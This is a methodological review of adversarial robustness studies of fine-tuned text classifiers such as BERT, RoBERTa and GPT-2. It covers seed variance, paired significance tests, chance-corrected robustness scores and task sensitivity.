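The encoders and decoders that studies compare usually differ greatly in size. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both to find events such as accidents or elections in Bangla news. The encoders did better on clean text, but their performance dropped much more on misspelled text and on automatic transcripts of broadcasts. Training on clean text and transcripts together narrowed the gap considerably.

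Sijan and colleagues call this an architectural trade-off, but their design can't separate architecture from size or task. The encoders had 110 to 550 million parameters and the decoders 1 to 8 billion, and the larger decoders were more robust than the smaller ones. The tasks also differed. The encoders labeled every token of a sentence with one of 40 event types or none, whereas the decoders received one event type at a time and wrote out any matches. A misspelling that splits a word into more tokens gives an encoder more to label, a problem that decoders don't have in the same form.

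*Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides better-matched models, with pairs of encoders and decoders at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. At every size, the encoder led on two of three measures and the decoder on the third. The collection also includes encoders made from decoders and decoders made from encoders, which could help separate the effect of the initial training objective from that of the final architecture. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) directly compares training models to predict hidden words with training them to predict the next word. The first objective generally gave better results, but models trained with the second were less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning. All these results are for unedited text.

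Most robustness results for the newest encoders cover one model at a time. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) tested a ModernBERT fine-tuned to detect AI-written text, with attacked examples in its training data. The model separated human from AI text almost perfectly after simple character edits (AUC 0.998) and slightly less well after synonym replacement (AUC 0.962). After paraphrasing, it detected only 51% of AI texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts. Any encoder trained this way could show the same pattern, so it can't be attributed to ModernBERT's architecture.

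A comparison of several recent encoders can still confuse the effect of architecture with other causes. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five Arabic and multilingual encoders fine-tuned on the sentiment of tweets. Adding diacritics, the optional vowel marks of Arabic, cut the accuracy of some models by 92%. The fine-tuning data contained no diacritics, so the drop may be due to unfamiliar symbols more than to a weakness of any design. After adversarial training, the most robust model was MARBERT. Its pretraining text included dialects, and many of the tweets were in dialect, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its architecture.

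The most closely matched comparison of recent designs is *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025), which tested French versions of RoBERTa, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT with the same pretraining data and tokenizer. On product reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy was 95.1%, DeBERTaV3's 95.6% and ModernBERT's 95.2%. On sentence inference, a harder task, the figures were 81.8%, 84.8% and 83.3%. DeBERTaV3 kept its own training objective, detecting replaced tokens, so its lead may not come from its attention mechanism. It also needed only one pass over the data, while ModernBERT made about three.

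Antoun and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, but their RoBERTa and ModernBERT versions are a good starting point for a robustness test. Both were trained to predict hidden words, and both receive a typo as the same tokens. Their accuracy on product reviews is also nearly equal. A difference in flip rate between them would be hard to attribute to the tokenizer, the type of objective or the pretraining text.

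## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from chance variation

Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder can react differently to the same edit. The difference may come from the fine-tuning data or the length of training, but random choices in each training run can also cause it, even when every setting is the same.

### What fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning can affect the outcome of an edit in four ways:

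- It sets the head direction.
- It changes the margins. The usual training loss keeps falling as the correct label's score pulls further ahead, so margins tend to keep growing after a prediction is already right.
- It changes the encoder's layers, so the same edit produces a different shift.
- It can make the model rely on a few words that happen to predict the label in the training data, as BERT seems to do with "Linux" in news texts.

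To separate the effect of the head from that of the encoder, a tester can train only the head of one model, keeping its encoder frozen, and fine-tune all the layers of another on the same data. The tester then applies the same input edits to both. In the model with the frozen encoder, each edit changes the hidden states exactly as it does in the pretrained model.

The length of fine-tuning may matter too. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracked image classifiers during training. On one dataset, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most training methods. Accuracy under a gradient-based attack, which makes tiny changes to pixels, peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. The pattern may not hold for changes to words. Testing several saved stages of a text classifier on the same list of edits would help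 settle this and take little compute.

### Measuring how much each layer changed

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two models represent the same set of texts. For one layer, the calculation has four steps:

1. Run n texts through both models and average each text's hidden states into one vector. This gives a table X for the first model and Y for the second, with one row per text.
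2. Subtract each column's mean.
3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of texts i and j in the first model, and Lᵢⱼ is the same for the second.
4. Compare the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This is the cosine similarity between K and L. It is 1 if both models give the texts the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. Rotating all the vectors of one model or doubling their length doesn't change it.

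Neerudu and colleagues used CKA to compare pretrained and fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on the GLUE tasks. They calculated it for the embeddings and each of the twelve layers, using 100 sentences per task. In most cases, similarity fell gradually in the early layers and more sharply in the later ones, so fine-tuning changed the later layers most. GPT-2's last layers changed more than BERT's, but fine-tuning affected fewer of its layers. T5 changed in much the same way as BERT but more strongly, and on some tasks its similarity rose again in the last layer.

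BERT and GPT-2 changed least on RTE and WNLI, two of the smallest datasets in GLUE. Smaller datasets mean fewer training steps, which may fully explain why the models changed less.

The comparison between the three models is less reliable than the pattern across layers. Neerudu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves but downloaded BERT models that others had fine-tuned, so the training settings may have differed. They also averaged over all tokens, while BERT's head uses only the classification token. When they trained a simple classifier on that token at each layer, layers with lower CKA had a larger accuracy gap between the pretrained and fine-tuned models.

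### Why similarity to the pretrained model is not robustness

CKA compares two models on the same unedited texts, so it does not measure how either model reacts to an edit. Fine-tuning could lower CKA by making a model more robust, for instance by moving its representations of "superb" and "terrific" closer together.

CKA can also stay high when the hidden states change in a way that alters the head's predictions. Suppose the hidden states vary in only two directions, with a standard deviation ten times as large in the first as in the second, and the head direction is the second. A model that kept the first direction and lost the second would have a CKA of 0.99995 with the original, but its head would give every text the same label.

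Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this weakness in a real BERT. They split the variation in its last layer into independent directions and deleted them one by one, starting with those that varied least. Measured by CKA, the damaged layer differed from the original more than BERTs pretrained from different random starting points differ from each other only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier trained on what was left had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). An older measure, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other and takes the remaining distance, detected the damage once 85% of the directions were gone, when accuracy was 70%.

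Ding and colleagues also tested whether such measures predict accuracy on data unlike the training data. The measures sometimes did, but for one group of models none did better than chance.

### Keeping pretrained features during adversarial training

Keeping some of what the pretrained model learned can still help. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial training makes a model forget useful features from pretraining. They found that the weights moved steadily away from their pretrained values during this training, and moved further when it put more emphasis on robustness.

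Their method, RIFT, minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = error on the original text + β · (difference between predictions for the original and attacked texts) + α · (loss of pretrained features).

For the third part, a frozen copy of the pretrained model encodes the original text as a vector, and the model in training encodes the attacked version. The loss is low when these two vectors match each other better than they match the vectors of other texts with the same label. Comparing only texts with the same label avoids pushing them apart, which would work against the classification task. When Dong and colleagues compared texts across labels instead, accuracy under attack was 0.7 to 2.2 points lower.

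The table gives accuracy in per cent under two synonym attacks, PWWS and one that uses a genetic algorithm, each on 1,000 texts.

| Fine-tuning | BERT, IMDb: genetic / PWWS | RoBERTa, IMDb: genetic / PWWS | BERT, SNLI: genetic / PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 / 40.7 | 42.1 / 45.6 | 40.1 / 19.4 |
| Adversarial | 74.8 / 68.3 | 70.3 / 63.3 | 75.7 / 72.9 |
| Adversarial, weights held near their pretrained values | 73.9 / 69.1 | 69.3 / 64.4 | 75.2 / 72.6 |
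| RIFT | 77.2 / 70.1 | 73.5 / 66.3 | 77.5 / 74.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training, and RIFT adds another 1 to 3 points. Holding the weights near their pretrained values helped in two of six tests and hurt in four, so staying close to the pretrained model is not enough to improve robustness.

Robustness also fell when the pull towards the pretrained features, set by α, was too strong. For BERT on IMDb, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 74.8% with α = 0 to 77.2% with α = 0.1, then fell to 76.2% with α = 0.3. All these models also gave up clean accuracy for robustness, scoring about 78% on unperturbed IMDb reviews, compared with the 90.9% that Jin and colleagues measured for an ordinary BERT.

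### Ten fine-tuning pairs from Hugging Face

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, tested 20 models chosen from 45,688 text classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The 20 included ten upstream–downstream pairs, in which the downstream model is a further fine-tuned version of the upstream one. Both models in a pair are classifiers, so comparing them shows the effect of a second round of fine-tuning.

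Qin and colleagues ran six attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS, HotFlip and a method that paraphrases whole sentences, on 100 texts from each of four datasets of English reviews. The average success rate was 52.70%, and rates for individual models ranged from 30% to 78%. After the second round of fine-tuning, the success rate rose in all eight BERT-type pairs, by 16.84 points on average, and fell in both ELECTRA pairs. The abstract gives a rise of 12.60 points, which would match these results if it is an average over all ten pairs and the rate fell by about 4 points in each ELECTRA pair.

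The models' names show what their makers built them for:

| Pairs | Upstream model | Downstream model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate speech in English tweets | Harassment in Spanish tweets | rose by over 30 points |
| 2 | Sentiment of reviews | Sentiment of reviews | rose |
| 3, 4 | Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Central-bank statements; cryptocurrency | rose |
| 5 | Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Environmental, social and governance topics | rose by over 35 points |
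| 6, 8 | Sentiment in Chinese; in Japanese | The same | rose |
| 7 | Sentiment of financial news | Financial texts | rose |
| 9 (ELECTRA) | Signs of suicide risk | Signs of suicide risk | fell |
| 10 (ELECTRA) | Malay and English text | Malay and English text | fell |

Only the second pair clearly suits a test on English reviews. This matters because the success rate is the share of all edited texts that a model labels wrongly, including texts it would have got wrong without the edit. For a model that guesses between two labels, the success rate would be 50% even if no edit changed its answer. The average success rate in the study was 52.70%.

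The two largest rises occurred in models whose second fine-tuning was in another language or on a task other than sentiment. FinBERT can at least distinguish positive from negative news, but a model trained to sort texts into governance topics cannot be expected to label a film review correctly. The rises may therefore reflect worse classification of English reviews rather than greater sensitivity to edits. Measuring clean accuracy and flip rates on the same 400 texts would separate these two explanations.

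The same problem affects a second finding. Of the attack texts that an upstream model misclassified, its downstream model also misclassified 78.57%, compared with a general attack success rate of 58.24%. A text that both models misclassify even without any edit would count as a transferred attack.

The claim about ELECTRA is weaker still because it rests on only two pairs. If two falls were distributed at random among ten pairs, the chance of both being in the ELECTRA pairs would be 1 in 45, so the split looks unusual. But three of the other pairs share FinBERT as their upstream model, so they are not fully independent. Qin and colleagues also noticed the link to architecture only after seeing the results, and the ELECTRA pairs also differ from the rest in task.

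They suggest that this is because ELECTRA's pretraining task, spotting replaced tokens, resembles training against attacks. That could explain why ELECTRA models are robust in general, but not why the second model in each pair would be more robust than the first, since both had the same pretraining.

### How precise a rate from 100 texts is

If a model has a true success or flip rate p, the rate measured on n randomly chosen texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measured rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For p = 50% and n = 100, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the measured rate can be 10 points too high or too low.

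| Number of texts | 95% range at a rate of 50% | 95% range at a rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.8 points | ± 5.9 points |
| 400 | ± 4.9 | ± 2.9 |
| 1,000 | ± 3.1 | ± 1.9 |
| 10,000 | ± 1.0 | ± 0.6 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many texts. The difference between two models tested on separate samples of 100 texts has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

Qin and colleagues' averages are more precise than this because each covers 24 combinations of attack and dataset, but these combinations use only 400 different texts. The range for a model's average would be ± 4.9 points if all six attacks succeeded on the same texts, and ± 2.0 if the attacks were independent. Sampling error therefore can't explain a rise of 30 points, although it could explain much of a difference under one attack on one dataset.

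### Testing two models on the same edits

Comparing models on the same edited texts gives a more precise answer, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Suppose 1,000 edits produce these results:

| | B keeps its label | B flips |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its label | 878 | 12 |
| A flips | 30 | 80 |

A flips on 11.0% of the texts and B on 9.2%. If these rates came from separate samples, the 1.8-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of ±2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

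McNemar's test uses only the 42 texts on which the models behave differently. The other 958 don't help to show which model is more robust. If the models were equally robust, each of the 42 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b = 30 and c = 12, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 42 = 7.7.

Values above 3.84 occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so the test favours B. The 95% range for the difference shrinks to ± 1.3 points.

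The test assumes that the cases are independent. Ten edits of each of 100 reviews do not make 1,000 independent cases, because a review near the boundary may flip under many of its edits. A bootstrap solves this by drawing reviews at random with replacement, keeping all the edits of each drawn review together, recalculating the difference, and repeating this many times. For searched edits, the models can share original texts but not edited ones, so a paired test compares the outcomes of the whole attack on each original text.

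A non-significant difference between two models doesn't show that they perform equally well. *Persuasion Index* (2026) compared two versions of its own method, which had accuracies of 53.3% and 51.6%. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.43, so the difference could be due to chance. But an equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.095, which is too high to conclude that the versions perform equally well.

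Pairing would also help in judging RIFT. Its 2.4-point gain for BERT under the genetic attack on IMDb is smaller than the ± 3.7 points expected for two separate samples of 1,000. The gain is still credible because RIFT beat ordinary adversarial training in all eight combinations of model, dataset and attack.

### The same training with a different seed

McNemar's test compares two finished models, so it can't show whether the difference between them would persist if both were trained again. The random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices, usually controls the head's initial weights, the order of the training examples and dropout. In its comparison with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, *Persuasion Index* reports a highly significant difference in RoBERTa's favour. But it also reports that, across ten fine-tuning seeds on one of its datasets, RoBERTa's accuracy averaged 69.7% with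 a standard deviation of 13.9 points.

Models fine-tuned with different random seeds can have similar accuracy but make different predictions on the same unedited inputs. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. On the SST-2 film reviews, two runs disagreed on 1.9%.

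On some tasks, accuracy varied widely between runs. For one version of RTE, a small sentence-inference task, it averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Three successful runs near 84% and two at chance level would give roughly these numbers. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) also found the largest seed effects on small datasets, and the best of many runs scored far above the average run. Comparing two models by their best seeds is therefore fair only if both were run with the same number of seeds.

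#### One hundred BERTs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, which includes examples where simple word-matching rules fail. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both contain the same words. When subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing gives 50%. Nearly all the models did very well on examples where word matching gives the right answer.

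Classifiers with the same architecture, tokenizer, pretraining, data and clean accuracy can react very differently to a small change in word order. This result concerns over-stability, because the swap changes the correct label. Edits that preserve the label might produce less variation. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) reports similar instability on other specialised test sets for sentence inference and reading comprehension.

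The 100 models seem to have learned different solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that relied on word matching and those that used sentence structure sit in separate basins of the training loss. These basins are regions of weights with low loss, separated by weights with higher loss.

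#### When variation between runs is an illusion

Some variation between seeds comes from the test set. Two runs that are equally good overall can score differently because one happens to get a few more borderline test examples right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated this variation from real differences between runs by fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the measured error rate was 0.80 points for the base model and 2.24 for the large one. After removing the variation due to the test set, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08. The large model's runs therefore differed in quality much more than the base model's, which were almost equally good.

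Robustness doesn't always vary much between seeds. *TokSuite* trained one of its language models from two more starting points, and the model's average loss of accuracy under edits stayed at 25%. The data order was kept fixed, so this tested only part of the variation between seeds. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, had a standard deviation of 0.75 points in balanced accuracy over five seeds.

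At the other extreme, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds, with a gap of 83 points between the best and worst seeds. Because results vary this much, a tester has to measure the variation for each model, dataset and kind of edit.

#### Pretraining has a seed too

Fine-tuning the released BERT many times shows how one pretrained model behaves, but pretraining it again would give a different model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version five times per task. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer:

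| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, where word matching fails | 88.3% | 81.9% |

The pretraining seed matters most on the unusual HANS examples, where accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs. The released BERT and RoBERTa each come from a single pretraining run, so comparing them supports a claim about those two sets of weights, but a claim about the two pretraining recipes would need several runs of each.

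Sellam and colleagues also provide a bootstrap that draws both seeds and test examples at random. If each pretraining run has several fine-tuning runs, the bootstrap first averages their results. In one comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, the p-value was 0.005 when the bootstrap drew only seeds, 0.053 when it drew only examples and 0.132 when it drew both. Accounting for only one source of chance would have made the evidence for a difference look much stronger.

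### A crossed design

A crossed design tests every model on every dataset with several seeds for each combination. Each factor supports a different comparison:

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | One finished model and the kind of edit | How precisely the test measures that model's flip rate |
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained model, dataset and settings | How much chance in fine-tuning changes the flip rate |
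| Layers trained (head only or all) | Pretrained model and dataset | What changing the encoder adds |
| Pretrained model | Dataset, settings and edits | Whether these particular models differ |
| Pretraining seed | Pretraining recipe and data | Whether a difference belongs to the recipe |
| Dataset | Pretrained models and rule for edits | Whether the models differ in the same way on each dataset |

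Fine-tuning three pretrained models on four datasets, with ten seeds for each combination, requires 120 runs. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning BERT takes at most an hour on one Google Cloud TPU, so at that rate all the runs would take at most 120 hours. Giving every model the training examples in the same order removes one source of difference, but using the same seed number doesn't otherwise make runs of two architectures comparable.

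A fair test of seeds should also use models with similar clean accuracy. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with different seeds and kept those whose accuracy did not differ significantly. It then compared which words explained each prediction, using only texts to which all of those models gave the same label. Selecting models and texts this way when testing edits would ensure that a difference in flip rate does not come from differences in the original predictions.

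Running more seeds makes it possible to detect smaller differences between models. Suppose model A changes its prediction on 10% of edited reviews and model B on 15%, and the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points for both. With one run of each, the 95% range for the difference is about ±5.5 points, so the 5-point gap could be due to the seeds. With five runs of each, the range is ±2.9 points, and B is clearly less robust on these reviews. If both models change their predictions on 6% of edited news texts, the result for reviews does not extend to news, and averaging the two datasets would hide this.

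## Testing whether robustness depends on the task and the dataset

A paper that reports an effect of "the dataset" on robustness may be answering any of three questions:

- Does the task matter? BERT might react more strongly to the same edit after training to judge grammar than after training to judge sentiment.
- Does the training data matter when the task stays the same? Two sentiment classifiers might differ because one learned from film reviews and the other from product reviews.
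- Do the test texts matter? A single finished classifier might change more of its predictions on short reviews than on long ones.

Most studies fine-tune a model on one part of a dataset, test it on another part of the same dataset, and then repeat this with the next dataset. The training data and the test texts therefore change together, and often the task does too. These invented flip rates show what such a comparison can miss:

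| | Tested on film reviews | Tested on product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on film reviews | 10% | 6% |
| Trained on product reviews | 14% | 10% |

Training on product reviews raises the flip rate by 4 points on either set of test texts, and testing on film reviews raises it by 4 points for either model. The usual comparison uses only the two cells where training and test data match. The two effects cancel out between these cells, so both are 10% and the dataset seems to make no difference.

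Qin and colleagues found that the dataset had little effect on robustness, but they varied only the test texts, which were all English reviews, and did not retrain any of their 20 classifiers. The task or the training data could therefore still have a large effect.

### Eight edits across the GLUE tasks

Neerudu and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on the GLUE tasks with eight kinds of edit. Four of them deleted words (nouns, verbs, the first word or the last word). The others swapped words, changed characters, added irrelevant words or switched the gender of words. Some of these edits are not small. For example, when characters were changed, each one had a 10% chance of being replaced, which damages about four in ten five-letter words.

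The table gives their scores for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, in that order. The clean score is a correlation for CoLA and STS-B, and accuracy for the other tasks. The remaining columns give relative robustness.

| Task | Clean score | Nouns deleted | Verbs deleted | Characters changed | Gender switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.56 / 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.18 / 0.10 / 0.24 | 0.05 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.14 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.95 / 0.96 / 0.92 |
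| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.94 / 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.01 / 1.00 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 0.83 / 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.94 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.43 / 0.97 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0.85 / 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.48 / 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.58 / 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 |
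| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.01 / 1.00 |

After noun deletion, BERT keeps 92% of its score on SST-2 but only 18% on CoLA. Neerudu and colleagues conclude that the effect of an edit depends on the task, and at first this gap seems to be very strong evidence for that.

#### Deleted words change the right answer

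On CoLA, many of these edits make the original label wrong, as when "The cat slept" becomes "The slept". If deletion made every sentence ungrammatical, a perfect classifier would give them all the same label, and its answers would not correlate with the original labels. BERT's scores of 0.18 and 0.05 may therefore be low partly because it correctly labels edited sentences as ungrammatical. GPT-2's higher score after verb deletion, which the paper counts as robustness, could come from over-stability, meaning that it keeps the same label when the correct one has changed.

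Switching gender usually leaves a sentence grammatical, and all three models keep at least 92% of their CoLA score after the switch. But this is a mild test, because sentences without gendered words don't change.

#### A correlation falls faster than accuracy

CoLA's score is the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. If "positive" means grammatical, and TP, TN, FP and FN count the true and false positives and negatives, it is

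(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose a test has 700 grammatical and 300 ungrammatical sentences. A model labels 650 of the grammatical sentences and 170 of the ungrammatical ones correctly, so its accuracy is 82% and its correlation is 0.55. After an edit, it gets 560 and 90 right. Accuracy falls to 65%, which is 0.79 of its old value, but the correlation falls to 0.11, which is only 0.20 of its old value. The same predictions look moderately robust when measured by accuracy and very fragile when measured by correlation.

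Correcting SST-2's accuracy for chance makes the two tasks more comparable. After noun deletion, BERT keeps 0.83 of its above-chance accuracy on SST-2, compared with 0.92 of its accuracy without the correction. This is still far above the 0.18 for CoLA, but changed labels could account for much of the gap.

#### Models near chance look stable

The correction also changes how the other tasks compare. For BERT after noun deletion, it gives:

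| Task | Clean accuracy | After deletion | Always choosing the commonest label | Relative robustness | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5% | 86.0% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | 84.1% | 69.8% | 35% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| MRPC | 83.1% | 78.1% | 66.5% | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.8% | 74.5% | 50% | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 64.1% | 53.8% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.27 |

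MRPC has the highest relative robustness in this table but only the third-highest retention after the correction. RTE looks about as robust as MNLI before the correction but loses nearly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. So the tasks differ more after the correction. RTE's larger loss doesn't mean that models trained on it are more fragile, because deleting the nouns from "Steve Jobs worked for Apple" removes the information needed to decide whether another text implies it.

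The scores for changed characters on MRPC are even more misleading. They make GPT-2, which keeps 0.97 of its accuracy, look far more robust than BERT, which keeps 0.43. GPT-2's clean accuracy is only 72.1%, and a program that always answers "paraphrase" would get 66.5%, so GPT-2's relative robustness would have been 0.92 even if it had given that answer to every edited pair. The edit lowers GPT-2's accuracy to about 69.9%, which shrinks its lead over that program from 5.6 points to 3.4, so its chance-corrected retention is only about 0.6.

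BERT's accuracy falls to about 36% on the same texts, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Answering "not a paraphrase" every time would score 33.5%, so BERT probably shifts to giving that answer for almost every edited pair. A table of its predictions by label would show whether it does.

WNLI is the extreme case. BERT's clean accuracy is 65.1%, exactly what a program would get by always choosing the more common answer in the test set. BERT's relative robustness is 1.00 when nouns, verbs or the first word are deleted, which such a program would also get because its answer never changes.

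Low clean scores may also partly explain why Neerudu and colleagues rank GPT-2 as the most robust of the three models overall. GPT-2 had the lowest clean score on eight of the nine tasks. But its lead remains in some cases, such as noun deletion on QNLI, where GPT-2 keeps 0.70 of its above-chance accuracy and BERT keeps 0.60.

### How many parts of a text can change the label

The CoLA results reflect a difference between tasks, since some require the label to change after a small edit. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) measured this property in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*.

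The idea of sensitivity comes from functions that turn a string of bits into a yes or no. A function's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. Parity, which asks whether the number of ones is even, has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the answer. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at every string.

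Words need a different definition because they depend on one another. Block sensitivity divides a text x into separate blocks of words, P₁ to P_k, and measures how much the label f varies when plausible alternatives replace one block and the rest stays fixed:

bs(f, x) = max Σ Var(f, with only block Pᵢ replaced).

The maximum is over all ways of dividing the text into blocks. If f is +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and a share p of a block's plausible replacements produces "negative", the block's variance is 4p(1 − p). A block adds 1 if half its replacements make the review negative, 0.36 if a tenth of them do, and 0 if none do.

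Replacing only "gorgeous" in the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" hardly ever changes the sentiment, because the other adjectives make another positive word likely. Replacing a longer phrase can change it. Hahn and colleagues found only one sensitive block in this review and a block sensitivity of 0.93. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", they found three blocks that could each change the label and a block sensitivity of 1.88.

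To estimate this for whole tasks, they used XLNet to propose ten replacements for each block and usually a fine-tuned RoBERTa to label the results. The number of possible blocks grows exponentially with length, so they tried only some of them, which gives a lower bound. On 20 short reviews, where they could try every block, the full search gave an average of 1.59 and the restricted search gave 1.35, and the two estimates correlated at 0.95.

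Across 15 tasks, sensitivity was low for sentiment and other simple text classification, usually below 3 per text. It was also low for SST-2, QQP and STS-B, and highest for RTE, MRPC and a pronoun task based on the Winograd schemas. In one RTE example, a report on Steve Jobs leaving Apple implies that he worked there, and changing any one of five separate blocks could break the implication, for instance by replacing "Apple" with "Google".

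A fragile RoBERTa would make a task look sensitive when its labels are used to estimate sensitivity, so Hahn and colleagues had people label the edited versions of 60 SST-2 reviews and 30 RTE examples. Estimates based on human labels correlated strongly with those based on RoBERTa's labels (0.85 and 0.91). The human-based estimates were somewhat lower for RTE, but RTE remained clearly more sensitive than SST-2. In another experiment, 30 people rewrote texts to change their labels and found more separate places to do so in RTE.

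#### Why simple classifiers cannot handle sensitive tasks

A classifier that averages word vectors has a fixed limit on its block sensitivity, however long the text is. Suppose every word vector has length at most C, and the function that turns the average into a score has Lipschitz constant L. The proof follows the effect of replacing a block of m words in a text of n words:

1. The average moves by at most 2Cm/n.
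2. The score moves by at most 2LCm/n.
3. The variance of the score is half the average squared difference between two replacements, so it is at most 2L²C²m²/n².
4. The block lengths add up to n, so their squares add up to at most n². The total over all blocks is therefore at most 2L²C².

Such classifiers did worse on more sensitive tasks. The correlation between a task's sensitivity and the share of errors they avoided, compared with always choosing the most common label, was −0.71. It was −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining, but only −0.05 for RoBERTa. Hahn and colleagues suggest that models learn sensitive operations during pretraining that many tasks can use, so fine-tuning only has to add a simple classifier on top.

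#### A sensitive task is not a fragile model

Task sensitivity measures changes in the correct label, whereas a robustness test should count predictions that change when the correct label doesn't, a distinction Hahn and colleagues also make. Task sensitivity can still affect a robustness test, because careless edits are more likely to change the correct label when the task is sensitive. This could partly explain why Hsieh and colleagues' attacks usually succeeded more often on entailment than on sentiment.

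Training on a sensitive task might also make a model more fragile. To tell "worked for Apple" from "worked for Google", a classifier has to react strongly to one word, and it may then also react to harmless replacements. To test this, researchers could train the same model in the same way on several tasks and compare its robustness to edits that people have judged harmless.

Neerudu and colleagues' scores do not match task sensitivity closely. STS-B has low sensitivity, yet all three models lost about half their correlation when nouns were removed. These results are compatible because block sensitivity is measured using only plausible replacements, and a sentence without its nouns is usually not plausible text.

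### Do transformers prefer low sensitivity?

Transformers may favour functions whose output changes little when a single token changes. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond to random changes in individual tokens. It reports that transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs, convolutional networks and other designs on both image and language tasks. According to the summary in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), lower sensitivity was also associated with better robustness and flatter minima, which are solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly.

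The tendency toward low sensitivity appears even before training. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compared transformers and LSTMs with random weights. With common initialization methods, both had low sensitivity, but transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs.

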